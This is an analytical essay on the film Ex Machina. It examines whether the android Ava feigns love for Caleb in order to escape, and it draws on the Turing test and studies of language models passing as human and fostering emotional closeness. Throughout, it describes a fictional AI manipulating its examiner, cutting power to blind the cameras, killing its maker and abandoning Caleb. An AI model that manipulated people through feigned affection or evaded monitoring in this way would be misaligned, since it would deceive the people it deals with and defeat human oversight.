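# Feigned love as a means of escape in Ex Machina

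## What happens between Ava and Caleb, and what is he asked to test?

*Ex Machina* is a science fiction film written by the British novelist and screenwriter Alex Garland, and the first he directed. It premiered in London in December 2014 and reached British and American cinemas in early 2015. The story has four characters and is set almost entirely in one remote house. Caleb, a young programmer, has to judge whether Ava, a machine, has a mind. He comes to believe that she loves him and sets her free, and she leaves him locked in. Garland never settles on screen whether her affection was only a means of escape. If it was, her love was feigned, meaning that she showed signs of affection to get something from him. The term leaves open whether she could have felt affection at all.

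### The week in Nathan's house

Caleb Smith (Domhnall Gleeson) is 26 and writes code for Blue Book, the world's most popular search engine. He wins a staff lottery to spend a week with the company's founder, Nathan Bateman (Oscar Isaac), on an estate so large that the helicopter takes two hours to cross it. The house is a research facility, much of it underground, and Caleb's bedroom has no windows. His keycard opens only some doors, and he may not use the phone. When the power fails, every door seals until the generator recovers. Nathan explains that otherwise anybody could open the place by cutting the power.

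Nathan will not say what he is working on until Caleb signs a non-disclosure agreement that gives the company unlimited access to Caleb's data. Nathan then tells him that he has built an artificial intelligence and that Caleb will help test it.

Ava (Alicia Vikander) has a woman's face on a visibly mechanical body and has never left the rooms where Nathan keeps her. Caleb talks to her through glass. The BFI's review of the film, in the February 2015 issue of *Sight & Sound*, points out that Caleb sits in a small glass box while Ava walks freely around him, so he is the more confined of the two. The fourth member of the household is Kyoko (Sonoya Mizuno), who serves the meals, shares Nathan's bed and never speaks. Nathan says she understands no English, which lets him discuss trade secrets over dinner. She too turns out to be an android, an earlier model than Ava.

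Garland divides the film into seven numbered sessions. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ex Machina [film]* interprets them as a contest in which Caleb tests Ava while she studies his face, and she does it better. Over the first five sessions, she goes from small talk to telling him that she wants to be with him. She also causes power cuts that disable Nathan's cameras, and during one she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan.

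After the fifth session, Caleb learns that Nathan sees Ava as one version in a series and plans to make the next one after the test. Nathan will download her mind, add new routines and partly format it. Her body will survive, but her memories will be lost. Caleb gets him drunk, takes his keycard and finds recordings of earlier androids, one of whom asks Nathan three times why he won't let her out. Kyoko peels back some of her skin to show Caleb that she is an android too. Caleb becomes so unsure who in the house is human that he cuts open his own arm to check whether he is.

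In the sixth session, Caleb tells Ava that Nathan means to reprogram her, and says this is the same as killing her. She begs him for help, and he tells her his plan. That night he will get Nathan drunk again, take his card and rewrite the security protocols, and she will cut the power at ten o'clock.

Nathan has heard all of it through a hidden battery-powered camera. He refuses to drink and confronts Caleb with the recording. But Caleb had guessed that Nathan might be watching, and the night before he had changed the system so that a power cut opens the doors instead of sealing them. At ten o'clock, Ava walks out. Nathan knocks Caleb unconscious, goes after her and breaks off her forearm. Kyoko stabs Nathan in the back. He strikes her down, and Ava stabs him until he dies.

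The title card for the seventh session appears only then, though the session is hardly an interview. Caleb comes round and asks what happened, and Ava replies, "Will you stay here?" He stays. She repairs herself with parts from the older androids and covers her body in their skin until she looks entirely human. She then uses Nathan's card to leave through a glass security door, which locks behind her, trapping Caleb. He shouts her name, but she ignores him. The helicopter that has come to take him home takes her instead, and the last scene shows her in a city crowd. Garland does not show what becomes of Caleb.

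### Where the film came from

In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, Garland describes a friend interested in neuroscience who argued, much like the physicist Roger Penrose, that consciousness involves something nobody yet understands, and that once people understand it they will see that no machine can be sentient. Garland instinctively disliked this conclusion and began reading about AI to keep up with him. This led him to *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) by Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. In Garland's summary, Shanahan treats consciousness as physical and keeps going until he hits a wall of metaphysics, which he does not expect to happen. Garland got the idea for the film while working through these arguments, and Imperial College London's *DoC Academic advises top film director for "Ex Machina" Sci-Fi film* reports him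 saying that the book crystallised his thinking.

He then wrote to Shanahan, who became the film's scientific adviser. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), Shanahan says that the script was about 95% finished when he first saw it, that he corrected a few small phrases, and that he isn't sure whether he ever officially held the title. He also wrote the code in one window on the screen where Caleb reprograms the locks. Running it produces the ISBN of Shanahan's book.

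If Shanahan influenced the story, it was through the book, and he thinks he can see where. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that people do not normally infer from evidence that someone else is conscious. They meet a fellow creature that behaves like one, and they treat it as one. Caleb likewise never proves that Ava is conscious, but after spending time with her he finds that he is treating her as though she were. This is a fair description of how people deal with one another, but it also means that Caleb's growing conviction is not evidence he could offer a sceptic.

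### The test, and how Nathan changes it

When Nathan recruits Caleb, he invokes the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and a hidden human and tries to tell which is which. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it as a more definite replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to answer. *Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another, and they exchange typed messages so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The interrogator has to identify the woman. The woman tries to help, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and might, for instance, invent an answer about the length of his hair. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

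Deception was part of the test from the start, since the machine does well by causing a false belief, though only about what it is.

When Nathan asks Caleb to define the Turing test, Caleb says that a human interacts with a computer, which passes if the human doesn't know it's a computer. This is looser than Turing's own definition. After the first session, Caleb points out that the examiner isn't supposed to see the machine, but he has been looking straight at Ava. "We're way past that," Nathan replies, according to the Scraps from the Loft transcript, *Ex Machina (2014)*. He says Ava would have passed for human if he had hidden her and let Caleb hear only her voice. The real test, he explains, is to show Caleb that she is a robot and see whether he still feels that she has consciousness. Shanahan liked the line so much that he named the procedure the Garland test.

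Garland told Scientific American that he wrote Nathan's speech after one of the people he had asked to challenge the script objected that a Turing test needs blind controls. He did not name the person. Shanahan praises the line but does not claim to have prompted it.

Nathan's boast was science fiction in 2014, but for typed conversation it no longer is. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that such scores depend strongly on the prompt, and cites a much larger game, with over 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, in which players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time. Still, a machine can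 now pass for a person in a short text exchange, and few people would take that as proof that it feels anything, which supports Nathan's reason for moving on from that test.

The question Caleb moves on to keeps changing over the week. Nathan first asks whether Caleb *feels* that Ava is conscious. On the second morning, while Caleb is still worrying about examination formats, Nathan tells him to drop the textbook approach and asks how Ava feels about Caleb. In the fourth session, Caleb tells Ava that he is there to find out whether she has a consciousness or is only simulating one. *Robotic Pollocks in the Age of Amazon*, an essay on the film, takes this to be the question of what it calls a modified Turing test. It differs from Nathan's first question because a person may feel sure that a machine is conscious and be mistaken.

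### Nathan's three possibilities

That question comes up again on the last evening. Nathan asks whether Ava passed, and Caleb says that her AI is beyond doubt. Nathan claims to be a little surprised and asks whether they ever got past the chess problem. Early in the week, Caleb had said that playing a chess computer shows whether it plays well, but not whether it knows what chess is. Nathan now applies this to emotion, asking how anyone can know whether a machine is expressing a real feeling or simulating one, and whether Ava actually likes Caleb.

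Nathan then suggests a third possibility: Ava may be pretending to like Caleb, whether or not she has the capacity to like him. When Caleb asks why she would do that, Nathan says she might if she thought of Caleb as "a means of escape".

Nathan's distinction between simulating and pretending is easy to miss because the words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. Simulation, as he uses it, means showing the signs of an emotion without the capacity to have it. A recorded apology for a late train is a simple case. The recording can't feel regret, and it has no aim or intention to deceive the passengers. Pretence means deliberately showing a liking that one does not have. A salesman who can't stand a customer but asks warmly after his children is pretending. He has an aim, some idea of what the customer will believe and do, and a reason to keep the aim to himself.

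The third possibility, that Ava is pretending to love Caleb, leaves open whether she can feel affection at all. She might be able to love someone but not love Caleb. Or she might be unable to love anyone, but know what love looks like and what a lonely man will do for it, and imitate it on purpose. Either way, to pretend she must have wants, make plans and understand what someone else believes. This is the most humiliating of the three answers for Caleb, but the best one for Nathan, who hopes he has built a real intelligence.

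The list also omits the possibility that Ava both likes Caleb and is using him, as a prisoner could grow fond of a visitor she hopes will let her out. Nathan also contradicts himself. After the third session, when Caleb asked whether he had programmed Ava to flirt, Nathan answered that she was not pretending to like Caleb and that she had a crush on him, the first man she had met apart from her maker.

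Nathan still thinks he can prove that Ava is pretending, and he takes Caleb to a monitor. Earlier in the week, Caleb had watched on the silent camera feed as Nathan tore up one of Ava's drawings. Nathan says he did this as misdirection, to give Ava an example of his cruelty to show Caleb and to provide cover while he placed a battery-powered camera in her room. He then plays the recording, in which Ava begs for help, Caleb explains his plan and she agrees to cut the power. The recording is weak evidence of pretence, because an Ava who loved Caleb and was afraid of losing her memory would have said the same things.

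Nathan's case rests on how he set up the week. When Caleb asks what the real test was, Nathan answers, "You." He says Ava was a rat in a maze with one way out, which she could take only by using self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy on Caleb. Nathan had already admitted that the lottery was a cover, saying then that he wanted the most talented coder in the company. Now he concedes that he chose Caleb from his search history, which showed a decent young man with no family and no girlfriend. When Caleb asks whether Nathan designed Ava's face from Caleb's pornography profile, Nathan does not deny it. He also confirms that Caleb's only function was to be someone Ava could use to escape.

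## How does Ava win Caleb's trust and affection?

If Nathan is right that Ava saw Caleb as a way out, she had about a week to get her examiner to help her, with a glass wall between them and cameras running. Most of the decisive exchanges take only a few lines in the Scraps from the Loft transcript. Ava gets to know Caleb, gives him a reason to distrust Nathan and brings up his attraction to her before she raises the danger she is in. How much of this she planned is harder to tell, because Nathan had set up the situation and Caleb takes some of the steps himself.

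### From small talk to a plea for help

At their first meeting, Ava mostly answers questions. She says she has never met anyone new, only Nathan, and Caleb says this puts them in a similar position. She asks whether he hasn't met lots of new people, and he answers, "None like you." Before he leaves, she asks if he will come back the next day.

Ava starts the second session by showing Caleb an abstract drawing and saying that she never knows what her drawings are of. He suggests that she try drawing something specific. When she asks what, he says it's her decision and he's interested to see what she'll choose. She then asks if he wants to be her friend. He says of course, and she objects that their conversations are one-sided: "You learn about me and I learn nothing about you." When he asks where he should start, she repeats his line, saying she's interested to see what he'll choose.

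Film Comment's *Deep Focus* observes that Ava makes Caleb admit the imbalance between them as if they had always meant to be friends or lovers. But he came to examine her, which is a good reason to keep things one-sided. Caleb is charmed anyway, and later tells Nathan that her joke is the best sign of intelligence he has seen in her, because she had to be aware of her own mind and of his to make it.

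Caleb answers everything Ava asks. He lives in a very small apartment on Long Island, five minutes' walk from the office. He is single and has no brothers or sisters. His parents, both high school teachers, died in a car crash when he was 15, and he was in the back seat. He spent nearly a year in hospital and took up coding. Ava says she is sorry. Within a few minutes, she has learned that he has no partner or immediate family, and he has confided in her about the crash.

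Ava then asks Caleb whether he likes Nathan, whether they are friends, and whether they are good friends. Caleb is stumbling over the last question when the power fails. Ava tells him that Nathan isn't his friend and that he shouldn't trust anything Nathan says. When the power returns, she is in the middle of a sentence about listing books they both know, as though they had been discussing it all along. She asks if that's okay, and Caleb plays along.

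At dinner, Nathan says the power cut was the only part of the session he couldn't see and asks what happened. Caleb answers that nothing happened. It is the first time he lies to Nathan to protect Ava, and from then on he and Ava share a secret.

In the third session, Ava shows Caleb a new drawing of something specific, as he had asked. She tells him she has never left the room she is in. When he asks where she would go, she chooses a busy traffic intersection in a city, where she could watch people, and adds that they could go together. "It's a date," Caleb says, apparently as a pleasantry. She has him close his eyes, and when he opens them she is wearing a dress, a cardigan and a wig, which hide most of her machinery. She says she would wear this on their date, and that she would like them to go on one.

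Ava then asks Caleb if he is attracted to her, and says she sees signs of it in the way his eyes fix on her eyes and lips, and in how he holds her gaze or doesn't. This saves him from having to make an advance, and also makes the attraction hard to deny. She says that at night she wonders if he is watching her on the cameras, and hopes he is. Caleb can watch her from his bedroom and might well feel ashamed of it, but now he has her permission. When she sees that he is embarrassed, she says she doesn't want to make him uncomfortable.

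Less than halfway through the sessions, Caleb suspects that Nathan is using Ava's sexuality to distract him, like a stage magician with an attractive assistant. He asks Nathan why an AI needs a sexuality at all, when it could have been a grey box. His suspicion is right, but Nathan, the only person who could confirm it, talks him out of it. Nathan argues that nobody chooses what attracts them, puts the suspicion down to insecurity, and says that Ava has a crush on Caleb. He also volunteers that she is physically capable of sex and would enjoy it.

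In the fourth session, Caleb tells Ava that he is there to test whether she is conscious. She says that she hadn't known and that it makes her sad. It is hard to believe she hadn't known, since she had already complained about his cautious questions, though she may not have known what they were for.

During another power cut, Caleb asks Ava why he shouldn't trust Nathan, and she says Nathan lies about everything. Caleb wonders whether that includes the power cuts, which Nathan might be staging to see how the two of them behave when they think nobody is watching. Ava then explains that she causes the cuts herself. She charges her batteries from induction plates, and if she reverses the flow of power, the system overloads. Nathan has been blaming the people who installed the generators. Caleb could now end Ava's only privacy by telling Nathan, but he says nothing. A confession like this invites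 trust because the listener could use it against the speaker.

Events then start to support her warning. Caleb realises the lottery was a sham, since nobody would choose the examiner for such an important test at random. Nathan admits it, but lies again about why he wanted Caleb. Caleb watches on the silent feed as Nathan tears up Ava's drawing.

By the fifth session, Caleb has seen Nathan lie and bully. Ava now reverses roles with Caleb, saying that she will test him and will know if he lies. When he gives red as his favourite colour, she calls it a lie, and he concedes that at his age he doesn't really have one. She also rejects his first answer when he offers a memory from kindergarten as his earliest. He then recalls something earlier, a sound and perhaps the sky, and thinks the sound is his mother's voice. Ava has pushed him to drop his stock answers and share a private memory of a parent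 he has lost.

Then she asks whether he is a good person. Caleb tries to laugh it off and stop the test, but she persists, and he says he thinks so. She then asks what will happen to her if she fails *his* test, and whether someone might switch her off. When he says it isn't up to him, she asks why it is up to anyone, and whether people test him and might switch him off. He says no, and she asks, "Then why do I?" Having just said he thinks he is good, Caleb can't comfortably dismiss the question. She cuts the power, tells him she wants to be with him, and asks if he wants to be with her.

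Ava says the most important things to Caleb during the power cuts, apart from her flirting in the third session. She warns him about Nathan during one, admits to causing the cuts during another, and tells him during a third that she wants to be with him. She chooses when these private moments happen, and Caleb is the person she most needs to convince. Because the cameras are off and he appears to be her only audience, it is natural for him to assume she means what she says.

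Nathan soon tells Caleb what he plans to do with Ava's memory, which answers her question about being switched off. When Caleb next sees her, she says she waited all the previous afternoon and all night, and thought she would never see him again. She cuts the power, he tells her what Nathan intends, and she says he has to help her, which is the only time she asks him outright. He has already changed the locks by then, as he later tells Nathan.

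### What Nathan had arranged

Nathan chose Caleb for traits that each made him easier for Ava to recruit. Caleb had a conscience, so he would object to wiping a mind. He had no girlfriend, so he was free to fall for someone. Having no family left him lonely, with few people to miss him or talk sense into him. Garland makes a small joke of this on the first night, when Caleb answers "No one, really" after Nathan catches him trying to use the phone and asks who he wants to call.

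Nathan also designed Ava's appearance. If he based her face on Caleb's pornography searches, as he all but admits, some of the attraction she detects in the third session existed before she first spoke to Caleb.

Her skill with faces also comes from Nathan. He tells Caleb that he had great trouble getting an AI to read and duplicate facial expressions, so he secretly switched on the microphones and cameras of the world's mobile phones and sent the data through Blue Book. He says the manufacturers knew but could not accuse him without admitting that they were doing the same. The data gave him an almost unlimited supply of people talking and reacting to one another. Ava can therefore tell when Caleb is attracted, uneasy or lying, and can produce an expression to suit the moment. Her software also comes from Blue Book, because Nathan saw search engines as a map of *how* people were thinking,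 while his competitors saw only a map of what they were thinking.

Caleb hears all this before the third session. When Ava tells him that his expressions give him away, he already knows how she learned to read them, but knowing this doesn't put him off.

Garland works on the audience in a similar way. He told NPR that he wanted to present Ava as unambiguously a machine and then gradually remove the viewer's sense that she is one, while her machinery stays in plain sight. The sound design helps by combining the noise of her moving parts with a pulse a little like a heartbeat, and Garland wanted a "slightly nursery" quality to suggest innocence. Many viewers will therefore have warmed to Ava by the time Caleb decides to help her, although they have also heard his suspicions.

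Nathan also makes himself easy to dislike. Garland told NPR that Nathan is playing "a kind of meta-game" and may be knowingly presenting himself as predatory, misogynistic and threatening. If so, he helps Ava by making her warning about him more believable. But not all of it can be an act, because he did lock up a series of androids who wanted to leave, and he does mean to erase Ava's memory.

Nathan most clearly helps Ava on purpose when he tears up her portrait of Caleb. Caleb sees it happen on a silent feed, but the recording has sound. In it, Nathan tells Ava that Caleb can see them but not hear them, and calls the picture cute. She asks Nathan if it is strange to have made something that hates him. Then he rips up the picture. When Caleb asks him about it that evening, Nathan says he is going to tear up the dance floor and starts dancing with Kyoko.

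When Nathan tore Ava's picture, he expected her to use it as a sign of her love for Caleb as well as of his own cruelty. He knew she was trying to win Caleb's sympathy, and he gave her a way to do it. He planted the hidden camera on the same visit, between the fourth and fifth sessions, so he could presumably hear Ava say she wanted to be with Caleb and hear Caleb describe the escape. He had not been able to hear her earlier warning or her confession about the power cuts.

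Still, Ava does a good deal herself. Nathan says he gave her one way out, but nothing in the film suggests that he told her what to say. She appears to have come up with the idea of using her charging plates to black out the cameras. She decides when to ask about Caleb's family, when to bring up Nathan, and when to say that she wants to be with Caleb. Nathan gave her the ability to read faces, but she chooses to flirt with Caleb by telling him that she is reading his.

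### Caleb acts a day early

Nathan believes what he hears in his recording of the escape plan. In it, Caleb says that he will get Nathan drunk that night, so Nathan concludes that he only has to stay sober. When the power fails at ten, he is relaxed enough to ask how Caleb meant to change the locks, and he admits that the idea might have worked. Caleb then reveals that he changed them the day before.

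Caleb had wondered in the fourth session whether Nathan could see them during the power cuts. Ava told him that she was causing the cuts, but Nathan could still have been watching, and Caleb seems to have kept this in mind. So he described a plan for that evening that he had already mostly carried out. Ava only needed to know that she had to cut the power at ten, and he told her the truth about that.

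Ava also cuts the power during the sixth session, after Caleb has changed the locks, yet nobody mentions any doors opening. Caleb may have set the change to take effect only that evening, but he doesn't say so.

Caleb is in love, but he is shrewd enough to fool an extremely clever man who has him under surveillance, which he does by telling Ava something that isn't quite true. He judges Nathan well but misjudges Ava, probably in part because she had spent the week warning him about Nathan. Only Nathan warned him about her, and not until the last evening, when Caleb had already changed the locks.

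### How much of what she says is true

Ava deceives Caleb, but she tells him surprisingly few outright lies. She says that Nathan isn't his friend, and Nathan turns out to have chosen Caleb as a tool. She says that Nathan lies, and he has lied about the lottery and then about why he wanted Caleb. She says that she causes the power cuts, and she causes one at ten o'clock when Caleb asks her to. She fears being switched off, and Nathan plans something close to that. Even her daydream about the traffic intersection seems to have been sincere, since the film ends with her in a city crowd, but she had falsely led Caleb to believe that they would go together.

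There are exceptions. Ava probably knows more about the test than she admits, and Nathan doesn't lie about "everything". He is telling the truth, for instance, when he says he means to replace her.

Ava deceives Caleb mainly through her affection and what she lets him infer from it. She says that she wants to be with him, and he assumes that they will leave together and that she will still want him afterwards. She may or may not have felt any of this at the time, but she doesn't act on it once she is free. Caleb can check what she says about Nathan and the power cuts, and whenever he does, it holds up. This makes her credible, but he has no similar way to check what she says about her feelings.

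### What experiments on closeness suggest

Ava's complaint that Caleb learns about her while she learns nothing about him has some support in psychology. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), Aron, Melinat and colleagues tested a method for making strangers feel close in which both people reveal gradually more personal things about themselves.

In their first study, they paired students from a large psychology class who didn't know each other. Each pair received three sets of slips and had 15 minutes for each set. The partners took turns reading a slip aloud, and both did the task on it. Some pairs' tasks involved increasingly personal disclosure, while others' involved small talk. Afterwards, the students rated how close they felt on seven-point scales, one of which used pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. The average was 4.06 after the personal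 tasks and 3.25 after small talk, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

Two further studies found no significant difference in how close partners felt, whether or not they agreed on important attitudes, were told to expect to like each other, or knew that closeness was the goal. In the film, Nathan asks about Ava's feelings for Caleb and later tells him that she has a crush on him, which is a strong version of telling someone to expect mutual liking. On this evidence, Caleb's conversations with Ava may have done more than Nathan's hints to make him feel close to her. But Aron and colleagues could have missed a small effect, and they suggest that students in a study about getting close may have expected to like each other anyway.

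The method creates closeness quickly, but the feeling may not be very deep. On the overlapping circles, students who had done the personal tasks rated their new partner as closer than about 30% of comparable students rated their closest relationship. The researchers warn that people may use the scale differently in an experiment, and say they wanted to produce a temporary feeling, not a lasting relationship. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fast Tracking Intimacy* quotes their view that the procedure is unlikely to produce loyalty, dependence or commitment.

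Caleb shows something like loyalty to Ava. He steals from his employer, Nathan, sabotages the building and plans to leave Nathan locked inside. Talking with Ava could explain why he grows fond of her so fast, but the experiments give little reason to think that talk alone would lead him to do all this. He also knows that Nathan plans to erase her memory, has seen the recordings of the earlier androids, and believes he is a good person.

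Those experiments involved only humans. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026) adapted the method for text and replaced some of the human partners with a language model. Its two studies had 492 participants in total, all students at German universities. Each exchanged answers for about 15 minutes with a supposed partner of the same gender. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by real students or by PaLM 2, a Google model that the researchers had told to invent six students and answer as them.

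In the first study, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. They rated their closeness on a scale that this time had nine pictures of overlapping circles. After eight personal questions, those who had received the AI's answers gave an average rating of 4.48, against 3.85 for those who had received answers from real people. After small talk, the human answers scored higher, at 4.33 against 3.82, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected human partners to do better overall, especially on personal questions.

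They think the AI did better because it disclosed more. Its answers scored about 38 on a measure that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life, while the human answers scored about 32. Participants also felt closer to partners who disclosed more, although the correlation was only 0.24. This evidence is suggestive, but the comparison of answers included only six invented students and six real ones.

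Participants disclosed slightly more to the AI than to the human partners, but how much they disclosed was not significantly linked to how close they felt. If the same is true of Caleb, telling Ava about his parents may have given her useful information without making him feel much closer to her. He may have been affected more by what she told him about herself, that she had never left her room and that she hoped he was watching her.

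The second study is closer to Caleb's situation, because he always knows that Ava is a machine. Kleinert and colleagues told 170 further participants that their partner was an AI, which was true for about half of them. Closeness still rose by about 1.0 points over the conversation, compared with 1.2 when participants thought they were talking to a human. Participants who were told their partner was an AI felt less close at the end and wrote shorter answers, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower motivation. Bastian Schiller, one of the researchers, warns in Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* that someone could deliberately manipulate emotional closeness, which is what Nathan accuses Ava of doing.

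The experiment leaves out much of what happens between Ava and Caleb. The researchers chose to study friendship rather than romance, and they used prewritten answers that could not respond to what participants said. Ava responds to Caleb's every word and expression, and Nathan had apparently designed her face to suit Caleb's tastes. She also had less to make up, because she really had spent her whole life in one room and was in danger, whereas PaLM 2 produced personal stories for students who did not exist.

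## Did Ava feel anything for Caleb?

Ava never tells Caleb that she loves him. The closest she comes in the Scraps from the Loft transcript is "I wanna be with you", during the power cut in the fifth session. In Garland's screenplay, she starts to say that she loves him at the end of the sixth session, after Caleb has explained his plan, but the scene cuts to Nathan's fist splitting a punch bag before she can finish. By then the power has come back and Caleb has promised to help her, so she has little to gain by saying it. The line would have been some evidence that she was sincere, but Garland did not keep it in the finished film.

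Viewers can understand Ava's feelings for Caleb in four ways. Perhaps she felt nothing for anyone, and her tenderness was only a well-timed display. Perhaps she had feelings, such as hatred of Nathan and a longing to get out, but none for Caleb. She could also have been fond of Caleb but wanted her freedom more. Or perhaps she cared about him during the week but had stopped by the time she walked past his door. Whether Ava could feel at all is a separate question from whether she felt anything for Caleb, and a scene that helps answer one may not help answer the other.

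### Could she feel anything at all?

The best evidence that Ava felt nothing is her behaviour once she gets out. She is tender towards Caleb only while she needs him. After he has opened the doors, she doesn't thank him, explain herself or say goodbye. She kills Nathan without visible distress and takes an arm and skin from the earlier androids. She only glances at the body of Kyoko, who had stabbed Nathan moments after he broke Ava's arm. Nathan had also trained Ava on a vast stock of human faces and voices, so she could presumably produce a loving look without feeling love.

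In Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending* (2020), Garland complained that many viewers assumed Ava was "just a cold bad robot doing cold bad things".

Ava's blank face at the end is weaker evidence than it looks that she felt nothing for Caleb. Throughout the week, she used her expressions to influence people. With Nathan dead and Caleb no longer useful, she had nobody left to influence, so she might have kept her face still whether or not she felt anything.

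One remark also suggests that Ava has feelings. After Nathan tells her that Caleb can't hear them, and just before he tears up her portrait of Caleb, she asks him whether it is strange to have made "something that hates you". Most of what she says during the week helps her win Caleb over, but this remark doesn't if he can't hear it, and it could make Nathan more careful. The simplest explanation is that she hates Nathan and wants him to know.

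Even Ava's hatred may be feigned. She has told Caleb that Nathan lies about everything, so she may not believe Nathan about the sound and may be speaking for Caleb's benefit. If she can express affection without feeling it, she can do the same with hostility. But her affection was useful to her, which is a good reason to dismiss it, and that reason doesn't apply to her hatred.

Ava's killing of Nathan is weaker evidence of her feelings, because he was about to drag her back to her room. In /Film's *Alex Garland And Oscar Isaac Explain And Dissect The Ending*, the interviewer says that Ava killed Nathan and abandoned Caleb for her own sake, and Isaac, who plays Nathan, answers that she did it to survive.

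Nathan should know better than anyone whether Ava can feel, but he contradicts himself. He first tells Caleb that her flirting "isn't an algorithm to fake you out" and later suggests that she may be pretending to like him. Each statement suited his purpose at the time. Midweek, he needed Caleb to keep believing in her, because a warning would have spoiled the experiment. By the end, he wanted to show that the experiment had worked. He doesn't claim either time to have looked into her mind, and infers what she feels from what she does, as Caleb has to.

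Nathan also lists empathy among the abilities Ava used to escape. Empathy can mean working out what another person feels or caring about it. A successful con artist has to read people well, and caring about them would get in the way. Ava can tell when Caleb is embarrassed or lying, so she can read people, or do something equivalent, but this doesn't show that she cared how he felt.

### The dress and the smile

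Garland twice shows Ava when she appears not to be performing for Caleb. The first time is in the third session, when she dresses for their imagined date while his eyes are closed. In *Capone chats with EX MACHINA's Ava, Alicia Vikander*, Capone described the scene to Vikander as calculated and manipulative, though not in a sinister way. Vikander replied that she liked the part where Ava is dressing and thinks nobody is watching. She said viewers can then see "the intensity and the feelings that she has", which she described as longing, and credited Garland with the choice to show it.

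Vikander is a good source on Ava's facial expressions because she performed them. But Ava is less alone than the scene makes her seem. A few minutes later she tells Caleb that she wonders at night whether he is watching her on the cameras, so she knows about them, and Nathan could be watching too. In the screenplay, Caleb also cheats by opening his eyes, following her shape through the clouded glass and shutting them again as she comes back.

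Even if the longing is sincere, Vikander doesn't say what Ava longs for. It could be Caleb, the traffic intersection she has just described to him, or a body that strangers would take for human. At the end of the film she covers herself in skin, puts on a dress and goes to the city. In the screenplay she is transfixed by her reflection in a mirror, naked and apparently human. Ava gets everything she might have been longing for in the third session except Caleb, though she could have had him too.

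After this transformation, just before she leaves the house, Ava crosses a room alone, looks back over her shoulder and smiles. Garland meant the smile to show that she is conscious. Bleeding Cool's *Ex Machina Director Shares His Take on the Film's Ending* repeats his explanation to Entertainment Weekly that the robot is on her own and she smiles, so "it must be conscious". He added that he hadn't put "a big flag" on this because he didn't want to shut down a conversation.

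The smile is better evidence of feeling than the longing, because Ava has no obvious audience left. Nathan and Kyoko lie in the corridor and Caleb can't get out. She gains nothing from looking pleased, so the natural explanation is that she is pleased. The smile doesn't prove it, though. Nathan built her to reproduce human expressions, and a machine that had learned to smile on reaching a goal might do so even in an empty room.

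Even if Garland is right that the smile shows Ava has an inner life, she could be feeling relief, triumph or delight at the thought of going outside, none of which requires affection for Caleb. She smiles while he is trapped in the building behind her, and she shows no sign of being sorry to leave him. So the scene Garland offers as proof that Ava can feel is also rather good evidence that she didn't feel much for Caleb.

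### Fond of him, or fond of him for a while

A viewer's impression that Ava is sincere is weak evidence that she felt anything for Caleb, because Garland set out to create that impression. WYPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015) quotes him as wanting the sound design to give her an "undamaged, untarnished quality". An argument that she liked Caleb therefore needs to rest on something she did.

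Ava's portrait of Caleb is one possible sign that she felt something for him. She had given up abstract drawings at his suggestion, and by the time Nathan came to her room she was drawing Caleb. She worked on the portrait alone, between sessions. After Caleb missed a visit, she told him she had waited all afternoon and all night for him. In the screenplay, she also cuts short a noise like a sob when he finally comes in. This looks like attachment, but a clever prisoner would also do it for a man who might free her, especially if he could use the screen in his bedroom to watch her draw.

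If Ava was fond of Caleb and left him anyway, she presumably thought he threatened her freedom. She had some reason to, since he knew she was a machine, worked for the company that built her, and expected to be with her once they were out. Isaac told /Film that Nathan hadn't foreseen a man who would let her escape "and then marry her". Ava could have liked Caleb and still not wanted to begin her life outside with someone who knew her secret and thought she owed it to him to stay.

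That explains why she would go without him, but not why she leaves him shut in. She may not have realised at first that he couldn't follow. He had his own keycard, and she knew that his changes to the locks had opened her door. But when he shouts her name, she keeps walking and doesn't come back to the door, even to explain. She could do this and still be fond of him, but an observer couldn't distinguish that from her feeling nothing.

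If Ava cared about Caleb and then stopped, she could have meant what she said during the week, and Nathan's talk of a crush would be accurate. Ava gives her age as "one", without saying whether she means a year or a day, and Caleb was the first man she had met apart from her maker, so it would not be surprising if she grew attached to him suddenly and then suddenly lost interest. Nathan's contradictory statements could both be true if her feelings changed between the third session and the last evening, although he doesn't suggest this.

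Ava's last words to Caleb, "Will you stay here?", are an odd thing to ask someone she has already decided to abandon. She might have meant to come back for him once she had repaired herself. In the screenplay, it is still night when she asks and dawn by the time she is dressed, so she has a few hours to change her mind. Finding the earlier androids in cabinets in Nathan's bedroom might have contributed. Caleb had known about them since the previous night, and he also knew that Kyoko was an android, but he planned to escape only with Ava.

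It is only a guess that this turned Ava against him, since nothing she says or does shows it. Garland never shows her making the decision. She could equally have asked Caleb to stay because she wanted him out of the way while she got ready. When he repeats her request as a question, she doesn't answer.

In an interview with Robinson (2015), *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions*, Garland said that human thoughts are largely hidden from the people who have them, but that Ava would be different. If someone asked why she was angry or scared, she could tell them. He didn't think this would deprive her of an emotional life, and thought it might make her better than people because she would have no unconscious motives.

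A human prisoner might persuade herself that she loved the visitor who could free her, and realize a month after her release that she had mainly loved the prospect of leaving. She would have misled him without lying. Ava, as Garland imagines her, could not make that mistake. She could still have changed her mind later, but she would have known all week whether she wanted Caleb or only the way out.

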